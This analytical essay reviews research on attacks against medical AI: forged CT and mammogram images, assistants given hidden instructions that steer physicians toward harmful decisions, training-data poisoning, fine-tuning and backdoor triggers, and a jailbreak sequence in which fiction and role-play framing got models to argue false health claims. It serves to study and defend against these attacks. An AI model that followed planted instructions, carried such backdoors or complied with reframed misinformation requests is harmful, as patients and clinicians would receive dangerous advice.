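In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) set out to alter lung scans so convincingly that both radiologists and software would misdiagnose the patient. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Their program cuts a small cube out of a CT scan, blanks the middle, and fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. One version, trained on nodules at least 10 mm across, adds a new nodule. The other, trained on tiny benign nodules, adds what looks like healthy lung. The training scans came from a free public collection, and each version took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

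An attacker also needs access to the scans. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network unencrypted.

In the blind trial, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 complete lung scans. Twenty scans were unaltered, ten with cancer and ten without. Mirsky and colleagues had altered the other 60, adding one to four nodules to 30 healthy scans and removing every nodule from 30 scans with cancer. They did not tell the radiologists about the tampering or the purpose of the experiment. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. Mirsky and colleagues also ran the scans through a program that had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a million-dollar competition for diagnosing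 lung cancer.

| Reader | Untouched scans diagnosed correctly (of 20) | Added cancer accepted as real (of 30) | Removed cancer missed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years | 19 | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 20 | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| Software | 20 | 30 | 26 |

The radiologists got 59 of 60 diagnoses right on the untouched scans and 10 of 180 right on the altered ones. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and all of them needed follow-up. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed abnormal, only one radiologist mentioned anything, and that was some noise where the attack had removed a nodule. The software did no better. The paper claims it misdiagnosed every altered patient, but the paper's table shows the software still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose nodules the attack had removed.

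Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find fake nodules and places where a nodule was missing in 20 more scans, five of each kind. The attack still succeeded in 60% of cases with added cancer and 87% of cases with removed cancer. Elsewhere the paper gives these rates as 70% and 90%. The higher figures seem to count the software as wrong every time, since three radiologists at 60% and one program at 100% average 70%. The same calculation explains why the paper gives both 94% and 95.8% for removals in the blind trial, though neither figure matches the 81 of 90 radiologist readings (90%) in its table.

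The warning helped the radiologists least with removals, which leave nothing suspicious to look at. They recognised removals at 2 of the 30 locations where the attacker had made them, and suspected removals at 5 of 23 locations where the attacker had removed nothing.

Radiologists can catch cruder forgeries. One of the three examined 20 scans, of which ten showed real cancers and ten were healthy scans with a saved picture of a tumour pasted in by a program. The radiologist recognised all ten forgeries but also called three real cancers fake. Mirsky and colleagues conclude that the crude method cannot trick a radiologist, whereas CT-GAN "succeeds nearly every time". This comparison is unfair because the radiologist in the pasting test knew to look for fakes. Under that condition, CT-GAN's success rate for added cancers was 60%, which is still far above the pasting method's zero.

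Three radiologists is a very small sample. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more would probably not have changed the results, because these three and the software agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But close agreement is unsurprising when scans have been edited to look clearly ill or clearly healthy, and it is weak evidence of how radiologists would perform if they had different training or could see the patient's older scans.

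The harm also depends on what happens after the scan. A biopsy could show that a tumour added to the scan isn't real, but only after the patient has been through a frightening diagnosis and an invasive procedure. If the attacker has erased a real tumour from the scan, clinicians have no reason to order a biopsy based on the image.

### Telling real mammograms from fakes

Zhou and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh measured the errors of software and radiologists separately. They trained a program to classify images as cancer or no cancer, using mammograms from 1,284 women. The program was fairly weak, with an AUC of 0.82. On test images, it recognised 44 of 74 cancers and correctly cleared 319 of 364 negative images.

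They then used generative networks again to alter the images the program had classified correctly. After they removed cancerous tissue from the 44 cancer images, the program classified 42 as healthy. After they inserted cancerous tissue into the 319 negative images, it classified 209 as cancer. In total, the attack changed the classification of 251 of 363 images, or 69.1%. The program's AUC on the forged images was 0.94 when measured against the diagnoses the attacker intended, so it separated fake cancers from fake healthy tissue better than it separated real cancers from real healthy tissue.

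The attacker in this study was well informed, because the network that judged the forgeries during training had almost the same design as the diagnostic program. An attacker without that knowledge might do worse, as happened with pixel attacks computed on substitute networks, but Zhou and colleagues tested only one diagnostic program and one kind of attacker.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them forged, and marked each as real, fake or unsure. They next studied 100 pairs of real and forged images, with the differences shown, and repeated the test on 440 new images.

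| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before training | Real images accepted, before training | Fakes recognised, after training | Real images accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

How many fakes a reader recognises means little unless we also know how many real images she rejects. The reader with 13 years of experience recognised half of the fakes before training, but she also rejected about a third of the real images, so she did little better than guessing. The reader with seven years of experience did best, but if 20 of 10,000 mammograms were forgeries, at her rates she would catch about 14 of them and reject about 600 real ones.

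This reader might mistake real mammograms for fakes far more often in a hospital. Before the main test, the readers assessed 100 real mammograms without knowing whether any were fake, and she accepted only 60% of them as real. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later seeing some fakes taught the readers what real images look like. A radiologist who almost never sees a fake would not get that practice.

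Training had mixed results. Two readers recognised significantly more fakes afterwards, but the least experienced recognised significantly fewer. Two readers became significantly worse at recognising real images. Zhou and colleagues still think education is worthwhile, and they point out that this training was minimal, with nobody there to explain the differences. They also expect hospitals to tolerate a few extra false alarms, but one reader rejected half of the real images after training.

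SC Media quotes the study's lead researcher, Shandong Wu, as saying that many of the forged images fooled experienced readers as well as the software. The readers did accept many forgeries as real, but they weren't asked for a diagnosis, so we don't know how often a radiologist would have repeated the software's mistake. They also worked quickly, spending an average of 7 to 19 seconds per image in the first round of the main test, and had no patient history. The images they saw were less detailed than the originals, which could hide traces of a forgery.

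### The same assistant with harmful instructions

Physicians increasingly use chatbots to discuss cases, and an attacker may be able to change the advice they get without touching patient data. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested this on 225 physicians from 42 countries. The physicians came from eight disciplines, but all had expertise in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system.

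Each physician made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI model. Each unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct option and one to steer them towards a harmful option. Experts determined by consensus which options were correct and which were harmful.

| Result | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
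|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision (of 225) | 21 | 190 |

After adjustment, harmful instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, while 49 did report something. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

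Some physicians probably resisted the misleading advice better than others. The experiment covered 2,485 decisions, or about 11 per physician, so each physician made five or six under each set of instructions if they were evenly divided. If every decision with the adversarial version had carried the same independent 49% risk of harm, about 97% of the physicians would have made at least one harmful decision, but 84% did. Easier cases might explain some of the difference, and Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience gave no clear protection.

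That contrasts with Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which a researcher named Xu says that experienced primary care physicians coped much better than less experienced users when an AI made mistakes. Xu attributes this to experts being able to compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know. The two findings may be compatible, because a model with harmful instructions can look for a plausible argument and adapt it as the conversation continues, whereas ordinary errors aren't chosen for how likely the user is to accept them. If this explains the difference, tests of how well doctors catch ordinary AI errors will overestimate how well they catch deliberate ones.

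The 47-point difference compares a harmful assistant with a helpful one, so it does not measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that separated the two effects in 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. This suggests that bad advice can reduce accuracy more than good advice improves it, but specialists may respond differently from students.

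Another reason for caution is that the study by Barrit and colleagues is still a preprint. The physicians were also deciding on written cases, where a wrong choice could not hurt anyone, so they may have been less careful. In an intensive care unit, a nurse or pharmacist might object to a dangerous order, or the patient's response might reveal the mistake. But a doctor there might have less time to question the advice.

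The experiment also assumes that the attacker controls the assistant's instructions. The attacker could be a dishonest supplier or an intruder, but few outsiders would have such access. Advertising is a more ordinary way to influence an assistant. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 medical scenarios, with and without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 48% with it. Only 30% of their responses mentioned the advertisement as part of the reasoning.

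The advertisements changed which of several reasonable treatments the models recommended, but did not make them recommend treatments that lacked evidence. This is much less dangerous than steering towards harm, but harder for a physician to notice. The effect varied widely by developer. Inc. Russia reports that an earlier version of the study found an increase of 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about two for Anthropic's.

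### What a clinician can still check

Clinicians had different evidence in each of the three experiments. In the CT-GAN trials, the attacker changed the image, so a radiologist could describe it accurately and still be wrong about the patient. A radiologist would normally check the Pittsburgh software's classification against the mammogram, but the attacker had changed both. In the physician experiment, the attacker changed only the adviser. The physicians had accurate case information and full authority to decide, but still made harmful choices about half the time.

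Digital signatures can reveal changes to images. The scanner uses a secret key to compute a code from the image data, and the viewing program checks that the code still matches. Any later change to the pixels breaks the match, so a signature would expose both a forged nodule and an attack that changes pixels too slightly to see. The standard file format for medical images already supported signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital's image archive use them. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not even encrypt their image traffic.

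In *Maliciously Tampering with Medical Imagery*, Schneier (2019) responded to CT-GAN that he did not think the device industry had considered data integrity and authentication at all. The existing signature feature suggests that some people had, but that hospitals were not using it. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing by the US health department (HHS), covered the attack's methods and possible mitigations.

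A signature only shows that the image has not changed since the scanner signed it. It cannot stop malware that alters the picture inside the viewing program after the check, or a dishonest clinician who tampers with an image before signing. Hospitals could also look for traces of forgery in the image, but one existing method, which detects breaks in a camera's characteristic noise, did not work on the CT-GAN scans unless it was modified, because CT scanners reconstruct their images mathematically, which changes the noise.

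A second reader offers limited protection if both readers see the same altered scan. In the blind CT-GAN trial, only one of the 30 patients with added cancer received a correct diagnosis from any of the three radiologists. Between four and nine of the 30 patients with removed cancer did. Even if every disagreement among the three radiologists had led to further investigation, most of the forgeries would have succeeded. An older scan or a repeat scan on another machine gives the second reader an image that the attacker may not have changed.

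For chatbot advice, a similar independent check could come from a colleague who has not read the advice, or from a physician who decides before asking the chatbot. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Deciding first should therefore help, though it may help less against a model that keeps generating arguments for a harmful option.

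Developers can also make the model itself harder to misuse. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes an experiment in which 20 models received unsafe clinical instructions. Adding a short reminder to verify or escalate dangerous requests reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The reminder may protect against a careless instruction or one that an outsider slips in, but an attacker who writes all of the model's instructions can leave it out.

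Clinicians can still check a tool's advice against independent sources. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) gives an example. Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care physician in Boston, had a patient who tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia. He remembered that the patient had had the same result months earlier and had not improved on treatment for it, so he suspected a false positive. He asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches medical literature, and its answer supported his suspicion. Rather than rely on that answer alone, he read its references before deciding to keep the patient on broad-spectrum antibiotics. Later tests supported the decision.

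Many doctors do not check so carefully. Inc. Russia cites a November 2026 survey of 3,379 American doctors by Doximity, a physician network. It found that 85% used AI at least weekly and two thirds said they regularly verified its medical information.

Checking the evidence behind a recommendation also fails if the source is fake. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written but fabricated research abstracts readily convinced acute care physicians to act on them. The FDA exemption depends on a physician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation independently. If the assistant supplies both the recommendation and the summary of the evidence, the physician needs to find the original study somewhere that the assistant does not control.

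## Language models trained on poisoned data that still pass medical benchmarks

False research can also get into a language model through its training data. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from public websites where almost anyone can publish. False text in the training data can affect the answers every user gets, whereas false text supplied during a conversation affects only that conversation.

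Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained language models from scratch on data that included fake medical articles. These models produced more harmful text than a model trained on clean data, yet matched it on standard medical tests.

### Fake articles in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Alber and colleagues worked with The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used to train language models. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical research, but a significant amount comes from Common Crawl, which copies web pages of unverified origin and could include pages published by an attacker.

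Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, to write realistic fake articles that contradicted accepted medical practice. They got past its safeguards without any systematic effort. A batch of 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts the total at 150,000 articles in 24 hours, enough for 5,000 on each of 30 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. One example from NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the research, is a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

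Alber and colleagues simulated the attack by mixing the fake articles directly into the training data instead of publishing them online. Their first seven models each had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was trained on clean data, and for the other six, fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. Each field had about 30 million tokens of fake text, so every article would have appeared roughly five or ten times in a model's training data.

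A further experiment tested much smaller doses of vaccine misinformation. It included models with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens. The lowest dose was 0.001% of the training tokens, about one million, or 2,000 articles that cost $5 to produce.

To measure harm, Alber and colleagues had each model continue phrases such as "side effects of" followed by a vaccine's name, then reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The lowest dose of poisoned data raised harmful content by a statistically significant 4.8%. This almost certainly means percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8% would be too small to detect in hundreds of passages.

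Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, reports that over 10% of answers were harmful when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, and over 7% when 0.001% was. Most answers were therefore harmless, and at the 7% rate someone who asked ten questions would have about an even chance of getting no harmful answers.

### Why the average hardly moves

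Alber and colleagues tested their models on two general language benchmarks and several medical ones. The medical tests included 1,273 questions in the style of US licensing exams (MedQA), 4,183 from Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA) and 500 about research abstracts (PubMedQA). None of the benchmarks distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

One likely reason poisoned models still pass is that few benchmark questions cover the poisoned topic. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions do, and a clean model gets 80% right on every topic. A poisoned model that gets only 40% right on those 20 questions, but does equally well on the rest, would score 79.2% overall instead of 80%.

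| Questions | Number | Clean model right | Poisoned model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned topic | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| All other topics | 980 | 784 | 784 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 792 (79.2%) |

The overall fall is the topic's share of the questions multiplied by the fall within the topic:

$$0.02 \times 40 = 0.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The model now gets most questions on the topic wrong, but its total score has dropped by less than it could vary by chance. With 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 points. A test of 200 questions on the poisoned topic alone would make the difference obvious, because the clean model would get 160 right and the poisoned one 80. But the developer would have to know which topic to test, and an attacker can choose from thousands.

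Dilution cannot fully explain why the benchmarks did not detect the damage. Kowatek reports that at the larger doses, the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical topics that the attack had not targeted, and the benchmarks did not detect that either.

The question format probably matters too. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the highest. Suppose poisoning lowers the correct option's probability from 80% to 55% and raises a dangerous option's from 5% to 30%. The model still picks the correct option, so its score stays the same. When the same model writes freely, it selects words partly at random, so the dangerous claim will sometimes appear.

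These models were also tiny by current standards and were trained mostly on general text. If they scored close to chance on the medical exams, poisoning could not have lowered their scores much. Testing a model that does well on these benchmarks would show more convincingly whether they can detect poisoning.

### Fine-tuning a capable model on bad advice

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, ran such a test on GPT-4o, which got about 80% on MedQA. They fine-tuned it, meaning they gave the finished model further training on a smaller set of examples. A dishonest supplier could do the same and then distribute the altered model to hospitals.

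The examples came from 1,200 hospital discharge notes, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each patient, Yang and colleagues generated a proper and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. The harmful answers were arguments against the vaccine, prescriptions that combined ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, and test orders that included unnecessary scans. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation for the test patients after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned examples.

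| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

They then gave the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o three medical benchmarks.

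| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice, clean | 81.9% | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| Vaccine advice, poisoned | 78.9% | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| Drug advice, clean | 80.8% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Drug advice, poisoned | 80.2% | 71.7% | 61.2% |
| Test advice, clean | 80.2% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
| Test advice, poisoned | 81.5% | 72.7% | 64.3% |

Poisoned vaccine advice lowered the MedMCQA score by 3.7 points, and poisoned drug advice lowered the PubMedQA score by 6.5. Both drops exceed three standard errors, so chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain them. Yang and colleagues describe the scores as being at the same level, which understates these two differences.

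Even so, a hospital could not have used these scores to identify a poisoned model, because it would have only that model's scores and no clean version for comparison. The model with poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, while a clean model scored 61.6%. The model with poisoned test advice scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks.

Although exam scores are a poor way to detect this kind of poisoning, it is easy to find by asking the model about the affected task. The harmful behaviour appeared whenever someone did so, and 200 ordinary patient notes were enough to reveal it. A hospital would probably notice that a model advised most patients against vaccination if it tested the model on realistic cases from every planned task and had clinicians read the answers.

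Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of tampering that can be found without asking the model the right question. Poisoned fine-tuning tended to change the model's weights more, but an inspector would need a clean version of the model to know how much change is normal. Shrinking the largest weights reduced the attack's success for X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, and reduced it less for tasks where the attack was stronger.

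Rewording the questions worked better at first, lowering the fine-tuning attack's average success rate by 42.7% for GPT-4o and 16.9% for Llama-3.3. But an attacker who expects this defence can weaken it. When Yang and colleagues included reworded questions in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to 10.5% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3.

GPT-4 reportedly had an accuracy below 1% at telling clean answers from malicious ones. Random guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so the figure may instead be the share of malicious answers it recognised.

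An attacker with access to a model's weights may not need poisoned examples. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and it preserved performance on other biomedical tasks.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. To plant one, an attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples and pairs it with a wrong answer. The model learns to give wrong answers when it sees the trigger and otherwise behaves normally.

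*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a small model that answers questions about capital cities. The model learns to ignore wrong answers that users suggest in their questions, but some training examples start with a short phrase and teach it to agree with the user. After training, the model gives the user's wrong answer close to 100% of the time when a question starts with that phrase. Its clean accuracy stays at about 88%, the same as before the attack.

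*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, a backdoor attack on models that read clinical notes and predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The attacked models remained accurate on notes without the trigger. An attacker could add the trigger to a dying patient's notes to make the patient appear to be at low risk, which might delay urgent treatment.

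Ordinary validation cannot be expected to find a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs by chance in a fraction *q* of notes, the probability that a test set of *n* notes does not contain it is:

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a backdoor's trigger phrase occurs in one note in a million, there is a 99% chance that a test set of 10,000 notes will not contain it. Even if one note did, it would add only one error among 10,000 cases. Breaking the results down by topic would not help, because the model answers normally on every topic until the phrase appears. A tester could try to guess the phrase, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million possible two-word phrases.

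Rare triggers also limit the attacker, who has to get the phrase into the notes of the patients he wants to harm. A common trigger, such as a patient's age group or a frequent symptom, would activate the backdoor without further access. But it would also appear in the validation data, so a developer might find it by comparing error rates between groups of patients.

### How many false examples an attacker needs

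Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that adding more clean text does not protect a model against backdoors, although Alber and colleagues' use of percentages for their doses suggests that it would. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

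Yang and colleagues seem to disagree, since they conclude that complex medical tasks need a high concentration of poisoned examples. For CT and X-ray recommendations, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. But they varied the proportion within a training set of fixed size, so the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together, and their experiment cannot show which mattered.

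More clean text may dilute an attack on a topic even if it does not dilute a backdoor, and this difference might also explain the results. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model a different response. By contrast, every accurate article about vaccines counteracts the false ones. The Pile has an average of more than 200,000 mentions of each topic that Alber and colleagues studied, according to Kowatek. Nobody appears to have tested this difference directly on medical models.

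In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) apply to medicine as a whole the finding that a fixed number of poisoned samples can be enough, whatever the size of the training set. They write that 100 to 500 samples can compromise health-care AI, typically with success rates of at least 60%. One of their examples is a radiology program that misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients after an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a million others.

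Abtahi and colleagues' success rates come from a review of 41 earlier studies, not from new attacks. Their table lists these rates beside clinical uses such as diagnosis and documentation, but most of the experiments in it used general benchmarks or simulations. The imaging results come largely from collections of everyday photographs, with some medical images. Souly and colleagues' finding concerns language models, so it is little help in estimating how many poisoned X-rays would compromise an image classifier.

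The radiology case is hypothetical, as are the eight attack scenarios by Abtahi and colleagues. These include tampering with organ allocation records and sending hundreds of fake patients to clinics so that their invented histories enter the training data. The researchers rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. They rate none as high, which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care.

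The estimate that hospitals would take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years, to detect an attack is the researchers' own judgment. Their reasons are plausible, since poisoned records can look like ordinary data and privacy rules make it harder to compare patients across institutions. But they go too far in claiming that poisoning of clinical AI is only a matter of time, because their evidence shows only that an insider has the opportunity.

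### Checking the answers against known facts

Three simple corrections did not significantly reduce harmful content from the poisoned models. Alber and colleagues tried adding a reminder to follow evidence-based medicine, supplying a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The evidence against these corrections is limited because the models had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied text. The team also tested the first two at the lowest poisoning dose, where the harm was already small and an improvement would have been hard to detect.

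They had more success with a program that checks the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts in the form of two concepts and the relation between them. The graph, called BIOS, contained 416,302 such facts about 21,706 concepts. The check has three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks the model's answer into statements of the same form, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. A smaller language model finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
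3. The program looks up the resulting statement and treats it as potentially harmful if the graph does not contain it. For a negative statement, such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the result.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. NYU Langone quotes the first figure and says the method could provide "robust protection". The paper's supplement also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful. Out of 1,000 test passages, the screen would flag about 657 of the 715 harmful ones and 161, or about 56%, of the 285 harmless ones.

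That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in a hospital. If 100 of every 10,000 answers were harmful, the screen would catch about 92 of them, but it would also flag around 5,600 harmless ones. The harmless passages in the test may not resemble those from a good clinical model, so the real rate could be lower. But some false alarms are inevitable because a graph never contains every true fact. For example, UMLS, another medical database that Alber and colleagues tried, has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

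The screen would also miss errors that do not fit its format. A simple relation between two concepts cannot express a dose or a patient's circumstances, and the program cannot flag a warning that the model left out. Yang and colleagues found manipulated answers that recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. Ibuprofen does treat pain, so checking that relation alone would not catch the error.

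An attacker might also target the graph. Its makers extracted the facts automatically from PubMed articles and abstracts, so a fraudulent paper could add false facts to it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether a language model could help an attacker poison graphs built from the medical literature this way.

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the answers of several models instead, and having staff investigate when the models begin to disagree in unusual ways, such as about one group of patients. This could catch a backdoor when an attacker uses it, because a model without the backdoor would give a different answer. They have not tested the idea in practice and do not know how many alerts it would produce. It would also work poorly against false articles on the open web, since several developers may have trained their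 models on the same pages.

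## Medical exam questions rewritten by an automated attacker

Exam scores can mislead even when nobody has poisoned the model, because it may answer a question correctly as printed but get it wrong when someone rewords it.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built software that automatically rewords exam questions. They report that it made language models fail on 94% of the MedQA licensing-exam questions they had previously answered correctly. How alarming that is depends on how many attempts the software had and whether the reworded questions were fair. They first posted the study in August 2025 and have since revised it.

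### Up to five attempts at each question

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They first gave each model the standard MedQA questions and told it that only one option was correct. The median score was 86%. When they told the models that more than one option could be correct, the median fell to 80%. Fourteen of the 16 still passed the 60% mark, and four scored above 90%. But the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 fell by more than 35%, although the medical content of the questions was the same.

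For the attack, they took 100 questions per model, all of which that model had answered correctly. The attack is a loop:

1. An attacking program, built on o3, picks one or two of six permitted kinds of rewriting and applies them to the original question.
2. The tested model answers the rewritten question.
3. The software compares the answer with the answer key, which it has updated if the rewriting changed the right answer. If the model is wrong, the attack has succeeded and stops.
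4. If the model is right, the attacking program reviews the earlier attempts and answers, and tries something else. In the fourth and fifth rounds it combines more kinds of rewriting. After five rounds it gives up.

This is an adaptive black-box attack in which the program can make only the six kinds of change. An invented question illustrates them. A 24-year-old man has twisted his ankle playing football. He can walk on it, pressing on the bones does not hurt, and his pulse is 72. The question asks for the most appropriate next step: an X-ray, an MRI scan, surgery, antibiotics, or rest with ice and a bandage. The right answer is rest. The last column gives Pan and colleagues' rating of how likely each kind of change is in real use.

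| Rewriting | Change to the ankle question | Right answer afterwards | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the rest option | "None of the options are correct" | Low |
| Question inversion | The question asks which options are *not* the most appropriate next step | The other four options | Low |
| Choice expansion | Four more options appear, including an ankle brace | Rest | Low |
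| Narrative distraction | The patient mentions that his sister's dog has hurt its leg | Rest | Medium |
| Cognitive bait | Most colleagues would order an X-ray | Rest | High |
| Physiological impossibility | The pulse becomes 720, and a new option says that the text contains impossible information | The new option | High |

Most models failed within three rounds. The most resistant, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. Proprietary models failed on an average of 86.7% of theirs, and open-source models on 98%. Pan and colleagues ran the whole attack three times on three of the models, and the failure rates barely changed. For o3, the average was 77.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

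These figures allow a rough estimate of robust accuracy. A model that answers 86% of questions correctly, the median score, and then fails on 94% of those under attack has a robust accuracy of about 5%. For o4-mini, which scored above 90% before the attack, the estimate is about 28%.

### What the 94% counts

A question counts as failed if any of the attempts on it succeeded. Such a cumulative rate rises with the number of attempts, even if no attempt is better than the one before. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

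$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With five attempts, a cumulative rate of 94% corresponds to a *p* of about 43%, and o4-mini's 69% corresponds to about 21%.

| Success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 21% | 21% | 51% | 69% |
| 43% | 43% | 81% | 94% |

The 43% failure rate per attempt was calculated from the 94% overall rate by treating the attempts as independent, although the attacking program changed tactics after each unsuccessful attempt. If all the failures had occurred within three rounds, the same 94% would correspond to 61% per attempt. That is close to the 60% average that Pan and colleagues found when they tested question inversion alone.

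The relevant rate depends on the threat model. The single-attempt rate better describes the risk for a doctor who asks a question once in good faith, though her risk is probably lower still because she isn't trying to cause an error. The cumulative rate applies to someone who wants to plant a misleading case description, because he can test wordings in private and use only the one that works. He would need to have the correct answer, as the attacking program did, to recognise a success.

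In a second study, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of DeepSeek and OpenAI models in February and March 2025. They asked each one to argue for a false or doubtful health claim and support it with two references. If the model refused, they asked again and presented the request as fiction. If it still refused, they asked it to play a doctor who believed the claim, and finally they repeated that request in a new conversation. They recorded which attempt succeeded.

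Of the 350 requests, 36% succeeded on the first attempt and 86% by the fourth. The table shows three of the seven models, with 50 requests each.

| Model | Complied at first attempt | Complied by second | Complied by fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 (28%) | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 (24%) | 49 (98%) | 49 (98%) |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, through Microsoft Copilot | 19 (38%) | 34 (68%) | 35 (70%) |

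DeepSeek-R1 looks the safest of the three models after one attempt, but after two it is far less safe than the Copilot model. The formula for independent attempts would be badly wrong here. The two DeepSeek models refused 74 requests at first, and the fictional framing reversed 73 of those refusals. Against the Copilot model, the third attempt never succeeded and the fourth succeeded once.

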